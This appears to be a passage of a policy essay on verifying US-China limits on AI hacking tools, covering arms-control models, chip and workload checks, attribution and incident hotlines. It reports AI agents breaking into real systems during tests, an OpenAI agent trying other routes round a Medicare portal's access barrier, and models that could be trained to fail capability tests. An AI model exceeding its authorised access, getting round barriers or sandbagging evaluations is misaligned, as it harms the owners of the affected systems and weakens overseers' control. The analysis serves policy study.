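The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They point out that AI has no comparable instrument, because no method of examining a model's inner workings yet produces evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

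Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons, drones and modern space technology in a "dead zone" of technologies that are used almost everywhere and whose military versions are hard to recognise. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, and failed partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Exploits are just as ambiguous, since companies use them to test their own defences. According to Vaynman and Volpe, competition in such technologies could prevent agreement even between equals who both wanted restraint. Parity in offensive AI would therefore not make an agreement any easier to check.

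Copying also makes counting less useful, because no inspector can prove that a state has deleted every copy of a model. A state that deletes 999 copies and hides one keeps the whole capability, whereas hiding 10 of 1,000 missiles would preserve only 1% of a missile force.

Being able to count weapons does not guarantee an agreement. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. By then, the two countries had decades of practice at checking such limits.

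### How much an inspection can safely reveal

States could often save money by agreeing not to build weapons, yet they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it helps the inspecting state win a war or an arms race.

In their model, one state can try to arm in secret while the other monitors it. Leaving out the discount for waiting, the first state keeps to the deal if

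[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The symbols stand for:

- λ, the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon
- τ, the chance that the monitor detects the work if it has not yet produced the weapon
- S, the most the other side can offer as a reward for keeping to the deal
- G, how much better off the weapon would leave the cheating state than having no deal
- k, the cost of trying to build it

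The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The inequality sets a minimum for τ, so a more valuable weapon, or one a state can build faster, requires closer monitoring. A second condition sets a maximum, above which the inspecting state would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection works, even though both states would be better off with a deal. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could let inspectors go anywhere.

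Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. It still obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the office in charge of hiding those programmes, because Saddam Hussein lived in the palaces and the office also guarded him. His fear for his safety was reasonable, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

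Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have exposed its weakness. The naval powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without an inspection agreement because they took years to build, usually in the open. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile sites at any time and place, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The INF Treaty became possible when negotiators agreed on narrower inspections, including the use of a sensor that could recognise banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing the details of other missiles.

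These cases fit the theory well, though other explanations are possible. Coe and Vaynman attribute the missile limits of the 1970s to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to missiles becoming easier to recognise. Neither change would do much to help verify limits on exploits, because satellites cannot detect them and they will probably continue to look like ordinary security tools.

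### What an inspector of exploits would learn

Suppose China and the United States agreed to keep at most 50 exploits each. China could prove that it had 50 by showing them, but the United States would then patch its systems, and China would have to find 50 more. The United States still would not know whether China had another 200.

Revealing only part of an exploit is safer, though AI makes it less so. If China disclosed that it knew of a serious flaw in a certain American router, the United States could run thousands of copies of an AI model on that router's code. In tests by Simecek and colleagues, cheap models that were told only which files to examine found most of the flaws. Experts would once have needed months to find a flaw from such a hint, but now it could be patched within days.

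Proving that a state has no hidden access to its rival's networks is harder still. If the United States wanted to show that it had left China's power grid, it would have to reveal where it had been and how it got in. China could then look for the same methods elsewhere, but it still would not know whether the United States had another way in.

Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that a state reveals its new weapon to bargain with it, and then loses the reward for compliance. A state with a new exploit would normally keep it secret. The term λ on the left side of the inequality then largely disappears, and monitoring must detect cheating more reliably to deter it.

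One option is a neutral monitor that sees everything but reports only whether each side is complying. Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may doubt the monitor's impartiality or fear that its rival will infiltrate the monitor, as the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq. A monitor that held both countries' exploits would also be a very attractive target for hackers.

States could more easily verify that a rival had given up exploits. If the United States reports a flaw to the software's maker and the maker publishes a patch, anyone can check that the flaw was real and that the patch closes it. The United States and a rival could each promise to report 20 serious flaws a year. Each would probably report the flaws it needed least, and neither would learn what the other still had, but they would make some software safer without inspections.

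### How likely detection has to be

A state has good reason not to cheat when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

The gain is how much better off the state would be if it got away with cheating than if it complied. The penalty is how much worse off it would be if the other side caught it than if it got away with cheating.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative payoffs for a pause in advanced AI development. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it secretly breaks the pause and succeeds, and 1.0 if the other catches it in time and both start racing. Successfully cheating therefore gains a country 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7, while being caught reduces its payoff from cheating by 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2. Cheating is unattractive if the chance of detection is above 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

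Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even when it is far from perfect. But at exactly 32%, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The calculation is about incentives, and it would not reassure a government that could not survive one successful breakout.

The penalty for cheating also has to be real, such as the loss of trade, the end of the agreement or a race that the cheating state would rather avoid. Damage to a government's reputation may not be enough. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States.

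### Why a pause becomes harder to police

Each side has to detect violations early enough to respond. In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI. Gan asks how long the leader would have to react if the follower secretly continued.

The follower needs longer than six months to catch up, because part of its progress comes from the leader's ideas, and that part shrinks as the gap closes. If the follower's own speed is constant, its catch-up time is

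lead × (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the ratio of borrowed progress to its own progress when the leader stops. If u is 3.9, the second factor is about 2, so a six-month lead gives the leader about 12 months. Gan's full model also gives 12 months at the start of the pause.

The two countries keep installing AI chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The later the follower starts cheating, the more chips it can use, so the leader has less time to respond even though the gap between their models has not changed.

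Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times a month it would produce proof of a secret programme if one existed. Each country loses 1.5 if the agreement fails (2.5 − 1.0), so it won't spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed cost, spending 1.5 would produce an average of 0.056 such findings a month.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Would both countries pay? |
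|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the two countries would not agree even at the start. If a response takes two months to organise, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research extends it to month 25.5, because cooperating becomes safer and more valuable.

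More equal rivals have less time to react when one of them cheats. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's basic cost no agreement could begin. Arguments for deterrence tend to overlook this drawback of parity.

The exact dates deserve little weight because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, and the model has no false alarms. When Gan instead used the much higher risk of catastrophe in the AI Futures Project's scenario, an agreement worked only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, racing was so dangerous that the leader would not carry out its threat to restart. The general finding that the same monitoring deters less when there is less time to respond holds up better.

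Gan counts the money and effort spent on monitoring but leaves out the harm from the secrets it exposes. If each government considered that harm as great as the burden of monitoring, the total burden would double, which is enough to prevent an agreement in Gan's example. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe could therefore prevent a pause that looks worthwhile when exposed secrets are left out.

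A limit on hacking tools would probably leave less time to catch cheating than a pause in all advanced AI would. If a country could get what it wanted from a secret hacking model within two months, then under Gan's payoffs the monitor would need to make 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

### Tools for checking chips and models

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of check that could work largely independently: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. If three independent checks each had a 12% chance of catching a secret programme, together they would have a 32% chance, which is just enough in Gan's example. But real checks may fail together, since a government that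 can silence whistleblowers can also coach the staff whom inspectors interview.

Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months. That covers training a leading model but not a hacking unit running a finished model on a few machines.

| Check | What it can show | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Declared chips are where they should be | Usable now at declared sites | Chips with no known owner |
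| Data-centre inspection | Roughly how hard the chips are working | Visits are possible now; sensors need more work | A meter can't tell hacking from other work |
| Workload records | What the chips did | Early research | The operator may leave work out |
| Cryptographic proofs | A calculation took place as described | Early research | They do not cover undeclared machines |
| Capability tests | What a declared model can do | Usable now if the owner cooperates | The owner may submit a weaker model |

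#### Chip counts

Inspectors could read each chip's unique identifier and compare it with a register. New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking AI agreements and concludes that finding hidden chips would be the first task to become impossible as violations need less computing power.

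The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Its survey of large data centres located only 15% of the chips, though it covered only sites that were easy to confirm from public sources. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But a hacking unit may need no more than 100 chips, and a room with that many looks much like any other room from above.

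#### Data-centre inspection

Inspectors could visit declared sites, install cameras and compare each site's electricity use with what its chips should need. Power readings alone are weak evidence. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that an operator could hide extra work equal to at least 41% of a chip's capacity. It also found that re-running the declared work and adding further restrictions could reduce the hidden work a meter could not rule out to about 6%.

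Better access also creates a risk, because a foreign inspector who closely examined the defences around a data centre's model weights would learn a lot about how to break them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that it may be easy to confirm that a data centre is secure enough to prevent chip theft, but harder to confirm the much higher level of security that protects model weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes switching off any AI hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify well enough. That rule would remove the doubt but could also shut down hospitals' and banks' AI systems, so governments would be reluctant to apply it to every data centre where someone might be hacking.

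#### Workload records

An operator could log everything its chips did and let the other side re-run a random sample of the logged work on computers both sides trusted. If the results matched, the log would probably be accurate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips. The design is schematic, and the device would provide only raw evidence of what the chips did, so someone would still have to judge whether the work was allowed.

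Re-running is less useful if a model gives slightly different answers each time, because an operator could blame any mismatch on chance or hide messages in the differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports a way to avoid this problem. When the researchers knew the key settings, they could predict a model's output to the last bit on several generations of Nvidia chips.

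A complete log of a state's hacking model would contain its exploits. The two states could have a sealed computer check the log and report only whether the state had complied, but both would have to trust the computer. Logging civilian data centres would be easier and would show whether anyone was using them for a secret programme, but it would reveal nothing about military ones.

#### Cryptographic proofs

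A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. In principle, China could prove that it had a working exploit for a certain program without showing the exploit, although naming the program would itself be a hint. It could not prove in this way that it had no other exploits, because a proof covers only the data a state feeds into it, and the state could leave some out.

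Proofs about AI training have similar limits. Kimpson and colleagues point out that these proofs depend on the operator's cooperation, and that a "hollow" model can pass some proofs about a model's answers with little computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines hashes with re-running parts of the work inside a protected area of a processor, so that customers can check that a company trained or ran a model as promised. Unlike a customer checking a job it paid for, a rival state also has to worry about jobs that nobody told it about.

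#### Capability tests

The two countries could also test the hacking ability of each other's declared models, using old flaws that software makers have already patched, as ExploitGym does, so that neither side would have to reveal an exploit it was saving. A high score would prove that a model was dangerous, but a low score would prove much less, since the owner could submit a weakened copy or train the model to fail. Inspectors would again need workload records to confirm that the model they tested was the one the state really used.

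Baker and colleagues warn that even a well-verified test may not serve the agreement's purpose, because a model that scores below an agreed limit by itself might exceed it with better supporting software or more attempts. They expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be ready soonest, because these need little new technology, while operators will probably be able to get around the technical checks until researchers improve them considerably.

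### The 2015 pledge on commercial spying

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when states cannot verify who has a technology, they should limit behaviour and watch for its effects. The United States and China tried this in September 2015. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement still allowed spying on governments and armed forces. It included no inspections, though the two countries set up regular talks and a hotline on cybercrime.

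The early evidence was encouraging but unclear. In June 2016, FireEye reported a drop in hacking by the 72 suspected Chinese groups it had studied, but the drop had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Other events may have contributed to it. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption. Some groups may also have become better at hiding, which looks the same as stopping in a security company's data.

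Other evidence suggested that China was breaking the promise. In October 2015 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies, starting the day after the agreement. In 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. That December the United States charged two men with stealing business secrets in a campaign linked to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

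These reports do not clearly distinguish a broken promise from permitted spying. A state that steals the design of a jet engine may want it for a fighter, an airliner or both, and the victim's computer logs show the theft but not its purpose. To prove a violation, investigators have to show that the government meant to help a company, for example by tracing the design to a commercial product years later.

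The deterrence condition could explain why the promise may have worked for a time. Washington had threatened sanctions shortly before Xi's visit, so China faced a visible penalty, and private security companies gave the United States a fair chance of detecting attacks. By 2018 the United States was imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, partly in response to the theft of technology, so China had less to lose by cheating. This interpretation is plausible, but nobody outside the Chinese government can confirm it.

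A similar pledge on AI could ban the use of hacking models against hospitals or power grids, whatever the purpose. Investigators would have to find an intruder in one of these systems and identify the state behind it, but they would not have to prove commercial intent. Each country could check its own networks without letting the other's inspectors in. But a government might not want to announce what it had found, since that could reveal how it detects intruders.

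### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil were rivals for much of the twentieth century, and both had nuclear programmes that could have led to weapons. Argentina revealed in 1983 that it had secretly learned to enrich uranium, which can fuel either reactors or bombs, and Brazil made a similar announcement in 1987. In 1991 the two countries created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), under which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also inspects both countries under a separate agreement signed the same year.

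ABACC's basic method is accounting. Each plant reports how much nuclear material it receives, produces and stores, and inspectors weigh the material, take samples, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. If a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of uranium and its products and waste contain only 980, inspectors ask about the other 20.

IAEA inspectors can check uranium without learning everything about how a plant works. In 2004 Brazil refused to let inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it wanted to protect its technology. Under a compromise, panels still hid much of the centrifuges, but inspectors could follow the uranium by examining pipes and other equipment around the machines.

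The two countries were also ready to cooperate. They had settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979, both returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, and neither had a nuclear weapon to give up. Their presidents visited each other's sensitive nuclear sites before formal inspections began, so each side had some experience of openness before accepting binding rules. ABACC therefore probably did more to preserve an improved relationship than to create one.

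Vaynman and Volpe's theory helps explain why Argentina and Brazil tolerated the inspections. Civilian and military uranium plants look alike, so inspectors had to go inside. But nuclear technology has few uses and is mostly separate from the rest of the economy and armed forces, so an Argentine inspector at a Brazilian enrichment plant would learn little about Brazil's aircraft, banks or telephone networks.

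The closest equivalent to uranium in AI is the time chips spend working. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its owner can account for only 6.5 million, inspectors could ask what the chips did during the other 700,000. The United States and China could each send inspectors to one civilian data centre to practise this accounting on work that neither considered secret.

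ABACC's inspectors can notice 20 kilograms of missing uranium, but their method would not work for exploits or model weights, because copying these leaves the originals in place. The inspectors themselves might also be a threat. An American inspector at a Chinese data centre might be able to leave with a password to the whole network, whereas a Brazilian inspector could not carry off an Argentine plant's uranium.

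## Accidents, false attribution and crisis communication

A government whose power grid has just failed may have only hours to decide what happened, while inspectors can take months to check a data centre's records. A rival may have attacked the grid, or somebody else may have done so and left clues pointing to the rival. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, may also have broken in without orders. A wrong guess could start a conflict even if both governments were keeping all their agreements.

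### How investigators attribute an attack

Attribution, or working out who carried out a cyberattack, usually starts with what the intruders left behind. Their malware may share code with earlier attacks, or they may have used servers and email accounts that a known group used before. Working hours are another clue. Intruders who keep Moscow office hours and take Russian holidays are probably either Russian or trying to appear Russian. Investigators also consider who would want the stolen files.

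Attackers can fake most of these clues. In February 2018, malware disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. It contained a technical marker typical of North Korean malware, but the security company Kaspersky showed that the marker did not match the rest of the program, so somebody had probably copied it. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

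A clue helps identify an attacker only if one suspect is more likely than another to leave it. Suppose investigators think states A and B are equally likely to be responsible, then find a tool that A uses in 80% of its attacks and B in only 2%. The chance that A did it rises to 80/82, or 98%. If B instead used the tool in 60% of its attacks, the chance would be only 80/140, or 57%.

### When rivals use the same models

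If both states hacked with the same AI model, the malware's style might show investigators which model wrote it, but not who gave the model the task. Even the model can be hard to identify, as it was in the July intrusion into Taiwanese government systems. Working hours and language would also be weaker clues, because AI agents can work at any time and write notes and code comments in any language. Copying another group's style used to take skilled people, but a model could probably do it from a few published samples.

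If somebody stole and published the weights of a shared model, more attackers could use it, and finding code it wrote in a network would be almost no evidence of who had broken in. An NSA exploit for Windows became equally weak evidence after an anonymous group published it in April 2017. According to the American government, North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry attack that May, and Russian military hackers used it in the NotPetya attack in June.

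The effect on attribution depends on how the rivals share the capability. Separately trained models may behave differently, which would help investigators tell them apart. Under supervised access, the owner has a record of each request, but the rival has little reason to trust it because the owner could have edited it. Joint control would give both states a copy of the log, so each could check whether the shared system was involved, but neither could rule out that the other had used a second system.

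Governments also gather evidence from outside the victim's computers by recruiting informants, intercepting conversations and breaking into the attackers' own networks. In 2014 Dutch intelligence officers reportedly got into a Russian hacking group's network and took over a security camera, which let them see who came to work. In the example above, an intercepted message that was 20 times as likely if A was responsible as if A was not would raise the chance that A was responsible from 57% to 96%.

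This is a strong argument against the idea that AI will make attribution impossible. But a government may not have an informant in the right place, or may be unwilling to reveal one to convince its allies or the accused state. An operation run mainly by AI agents would also involve fewer people who could talk about it. Such intelligence may take weeks to arrive, too late for the first decisions in a crisis.

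False blame also weakens deterrence. The earlier condition for deterring an attack, s × a × H > G, assumed that a state that held back would avoid retaliation. Suppose instead that if A holds back, there is still a chance f that B will blame A for somebody else's attack. Attacking then costs A only

s × (a − f) × H

more than holding back would. Let B's weapons survive with a probability of 0.95 (s), and let retaliation cost A 100 (H). If B would correctly identify A 60% of the time (a) and falsely blame it 10% of the time, attacking costs A an extra 47.5, well above a gain of 20 (G). If false blame rises to 45%, the extra cost falls to about 14, and A would benefit from attacking even though B is as good as before at catching it.

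### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In 2026, AI agents broke into real systems that their developers had not told them to enter. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that three of its models had compromised systems at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

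In its July account, Anthropic traced the three incidents to six of 141,006 test runs. The models had to find a hidden "flag" in fictional hacking exercises. They were told they had no internet access but were given no limits on where to look. A misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew. By September Anthropic had identified a fourth incident in tests built by the same partner, and a wider search had found no other cases as serious.

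The company's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matched what the developer wanted. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* points out that the September assessment contradicted this. Anthropic now judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A government that had passed the July explanation to a rival in good faith would have had to correct it six weeks later, and the rival might have taken the correction as an admission that the government had lied.

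In a separate incident, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

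In all the Anthropic cases, the models were being tested on hacking, with their usual cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI's intrusion into an Australian government website in June is more worrying because the agent was doing research. It met an access barrier on a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance system, and tried other routes until it got in. The Indian Express' *From Australia's Medicare to US government websites* reports that officials found no evidence that it had accessed personal Medicare information. OpenAI later alerted dozens of other institutions, including the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, that its agents had tried to access or interfere with their websites.

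Most of this evidence comes from the developers, who have reason to describe an intrusion as an accident and may have missed others. Still, the disclosures embarrassed them, and Australian officials announced the Medicare breach before OpenAI apologised for it. The incidents are good evidence that agents can break into systems without a government's involvement, but little evidence of how often they do.

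The time developers took to notice incidents varied widely. In another incident, an OpenAI agent in a restricted environment communicated with an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Anthropic found its first three incidents only by searching old records. Australia's government learned of the June breach almost three months after it happened (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* describes OpenAI's notice as a casual email that wished the government the "best".

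### An agent in a rival's power grid

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that finds software flaws, and a mistake connects it to the internet. The agent gets into a Chinese power company's network and restarts a control computer, cutting off electricity to part of a city. Nobody in the American government knows about the test.

| Time | What Beijing knows | What Washington knows |
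|---|---|---|
| First hour | Part of a city has lost power, and an intruder is in the grid's network | Probably nothing |
| Hours 1 to 3 | The traffic comes from an American data centre, and the intruder works too fast to be a person | Perhaps that a company has stopped an agent that left its test environment |
| Hours 3 to 12 | Security staff are searching other power companies and may find older intrusions | The company's first account, which may be incomplete or wrong |

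Beijing could not tell at first whether the blackout was an accident, a rehearsal or the start of an attack. If Chinese staff searching the network found hidden access that an American spy agency had planted years earlier, they would have good reason to doubt that the agent had arrived by chance. The White House would also need to ask its agencies whether the operation was theirs, and they might not want to discuss their other operations in that network.

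In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, US and Chinese experts warn that an AI system's cyber operation could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Automated defences could leave even less time. One country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate.

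If an American AI agent entered Chinese systems by accident, a phone call from Washington would help. But a guilty government would also claim it was an accident, so Beijing would want a costly signal of the kind Patell and Guest describe. The United States could stop the agent while Chinese staff watched the traffic end, then list every system the agent had entered and explain how it got in, so that China could shut it out. This would be a costly signal because a government planning to use that access would not want to give it up.

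Suppose Beijing initially sees a 30% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. It expects an innocent United States to provide the full list within hours 80% of the time, and a guilty one only 10% of the time. If the list arrives, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to

0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 5%

If it does not arrive, the chance rises to 66%. A crisis channel that stays silent could therefore be worse than having no channel, because Beijing would then expect less and read less into silence.

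An innocent government might have good reasons to respond slowly. The company's lawyers might object, or the agent might have used an unknown flaw in software that American power companies also run. Washington could begin by reporting which systems the agent had entered, and tell China about the flaw once the software's maker had a fix. It could also say that it was still investigating, which would be safer than giving a confident explanation that it might have to withdraw.

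If blaming an AI agent reliably prevented retaliation, a state could carry out a deliberate attack and call it a test that went wrong. The two countries could make this excuse less useful by agreeing in advance that each would pay for damage caused by agents run from its territory, whether or not the damage was intended. This would not require them to treat every accident as an act of war.

### The September agreement

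The United States and China began setting up a way to discuss such incidents in 2026. After a May summit in Beijing, they agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments described the summit's goal as "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by the term.

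Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, citing China's commerce ministry, reports that the first session of the AI talks took place in September, during trade negotiations between Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and establish a channel for AI incidents. The two governments described the agreement in almost the same words, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but they differed more over November's talks.

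| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel, September | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology, September | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" (SI) for AI | China respects the American wording but did not confirm that Xi had adopted it |
| Human control, November | Humans involved in military decisions, and no autonomous "major military actions" | AI should always remain under human control, with no separate rule for military decisions |

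The difference in terminology matters less than it seems. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But other people use "super intelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so officials would have to make clear that the channel also covers ordinary agents.

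A larger gap is that neither government has publicly defined an "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. In earlier talks, the two sides had considered notifying each other of incidents that reached the level of national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). An intrusion like the one into Australia's statistics portal might fall below that level, but the victim could not know this in the first hour.

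It is also unclear how the channel would reach the people who handle a military crisis. The dialogue's leaders, He and Bessent, are economic officials. The two countries separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If a Chinese power company called the police about an intrusion and an American company called its lawyers, the warning would have to pass through several organisations before it reached either the AI channel or the military one.

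The channel does not appear to be operating yet. The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Shortly before the November summit, AFP reported in The Straits Times that the hotline was still an idea the two leaders would try to bring closer to completion. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave November 27 as the date of the next dialogue session. As of December 5, neither government seems to have announced that the session took place or that the channel opened.

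### The November understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first part seems to cover every military decision and the second only large operations, so even the American account leaves the agreement's scope uncertain.

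VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that this understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xi had used similar words in September. The two accounts are compatible, but Beijing could later deny that it had accepted a specific military rule.

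Neither government has explained how the rule would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The rule would be particularly hard to apply to hacking. An AI agent that secretly enters a power grid may be working for an intelligence agency and may cause no damage for years, so its owner could argue that the intrusion was not a major military action, though the target would probably disagree. A human might also approve a campaign once and let the agent choose thousands of targets.

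### Proposals from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Experts from both countries have proposed more specific rules. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (肖, 孙 and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds, and both sides have published reports on what AI terms mean. Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published recommendations shortly before the September summit, which The Straits Times describes.

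Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted to explicitly ban AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and to protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same phrase for very different levels of autonomy.

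These rules would help most with accidents. If both countries were known to require human approval, it would be more plausible that an agent that entered a nuclear command system was out of control. But Sisson's rule restricts who may start an attack and would not stop a president from ordering one. The rule could even make a confirmed attack more dangerous, because the victim would conclude that a person had approved it.

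The proposals build on a November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

### Whether either side would use the channel honestly

Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University cites this as a reason to doubt the existing military hotline. Freeman adds that Chinese officials do not want to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. If that is right, an American president waiting for an answer would not know whether the silence came from a cautious bureaucracy or from hostile intent.

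China also has reasons for doubt. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent has argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because this is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve dominance, so it may suspect that Washington wants incident reports mainly to learn about Chinese AI.

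The suspicion would apply to almost any report. If China disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped, it would reveal something about the agent's abilities, and asking about an intrusion would reveal what its defenders could detect. Both governments would therefore have an incentive to report late or leave details out, even after a real accident.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls and access to American models. After a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled, it also recommends that delegations combine senior officials with technical experts. The exchange would avoid the hardest disputes, but it would not settle who must call whom after an intrusion. A narrow rule on reporting incidents would not require an arms-control treaty for AI, which Kyle Chan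 of Brookings told AFP was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### The missile-warning centre that never opened

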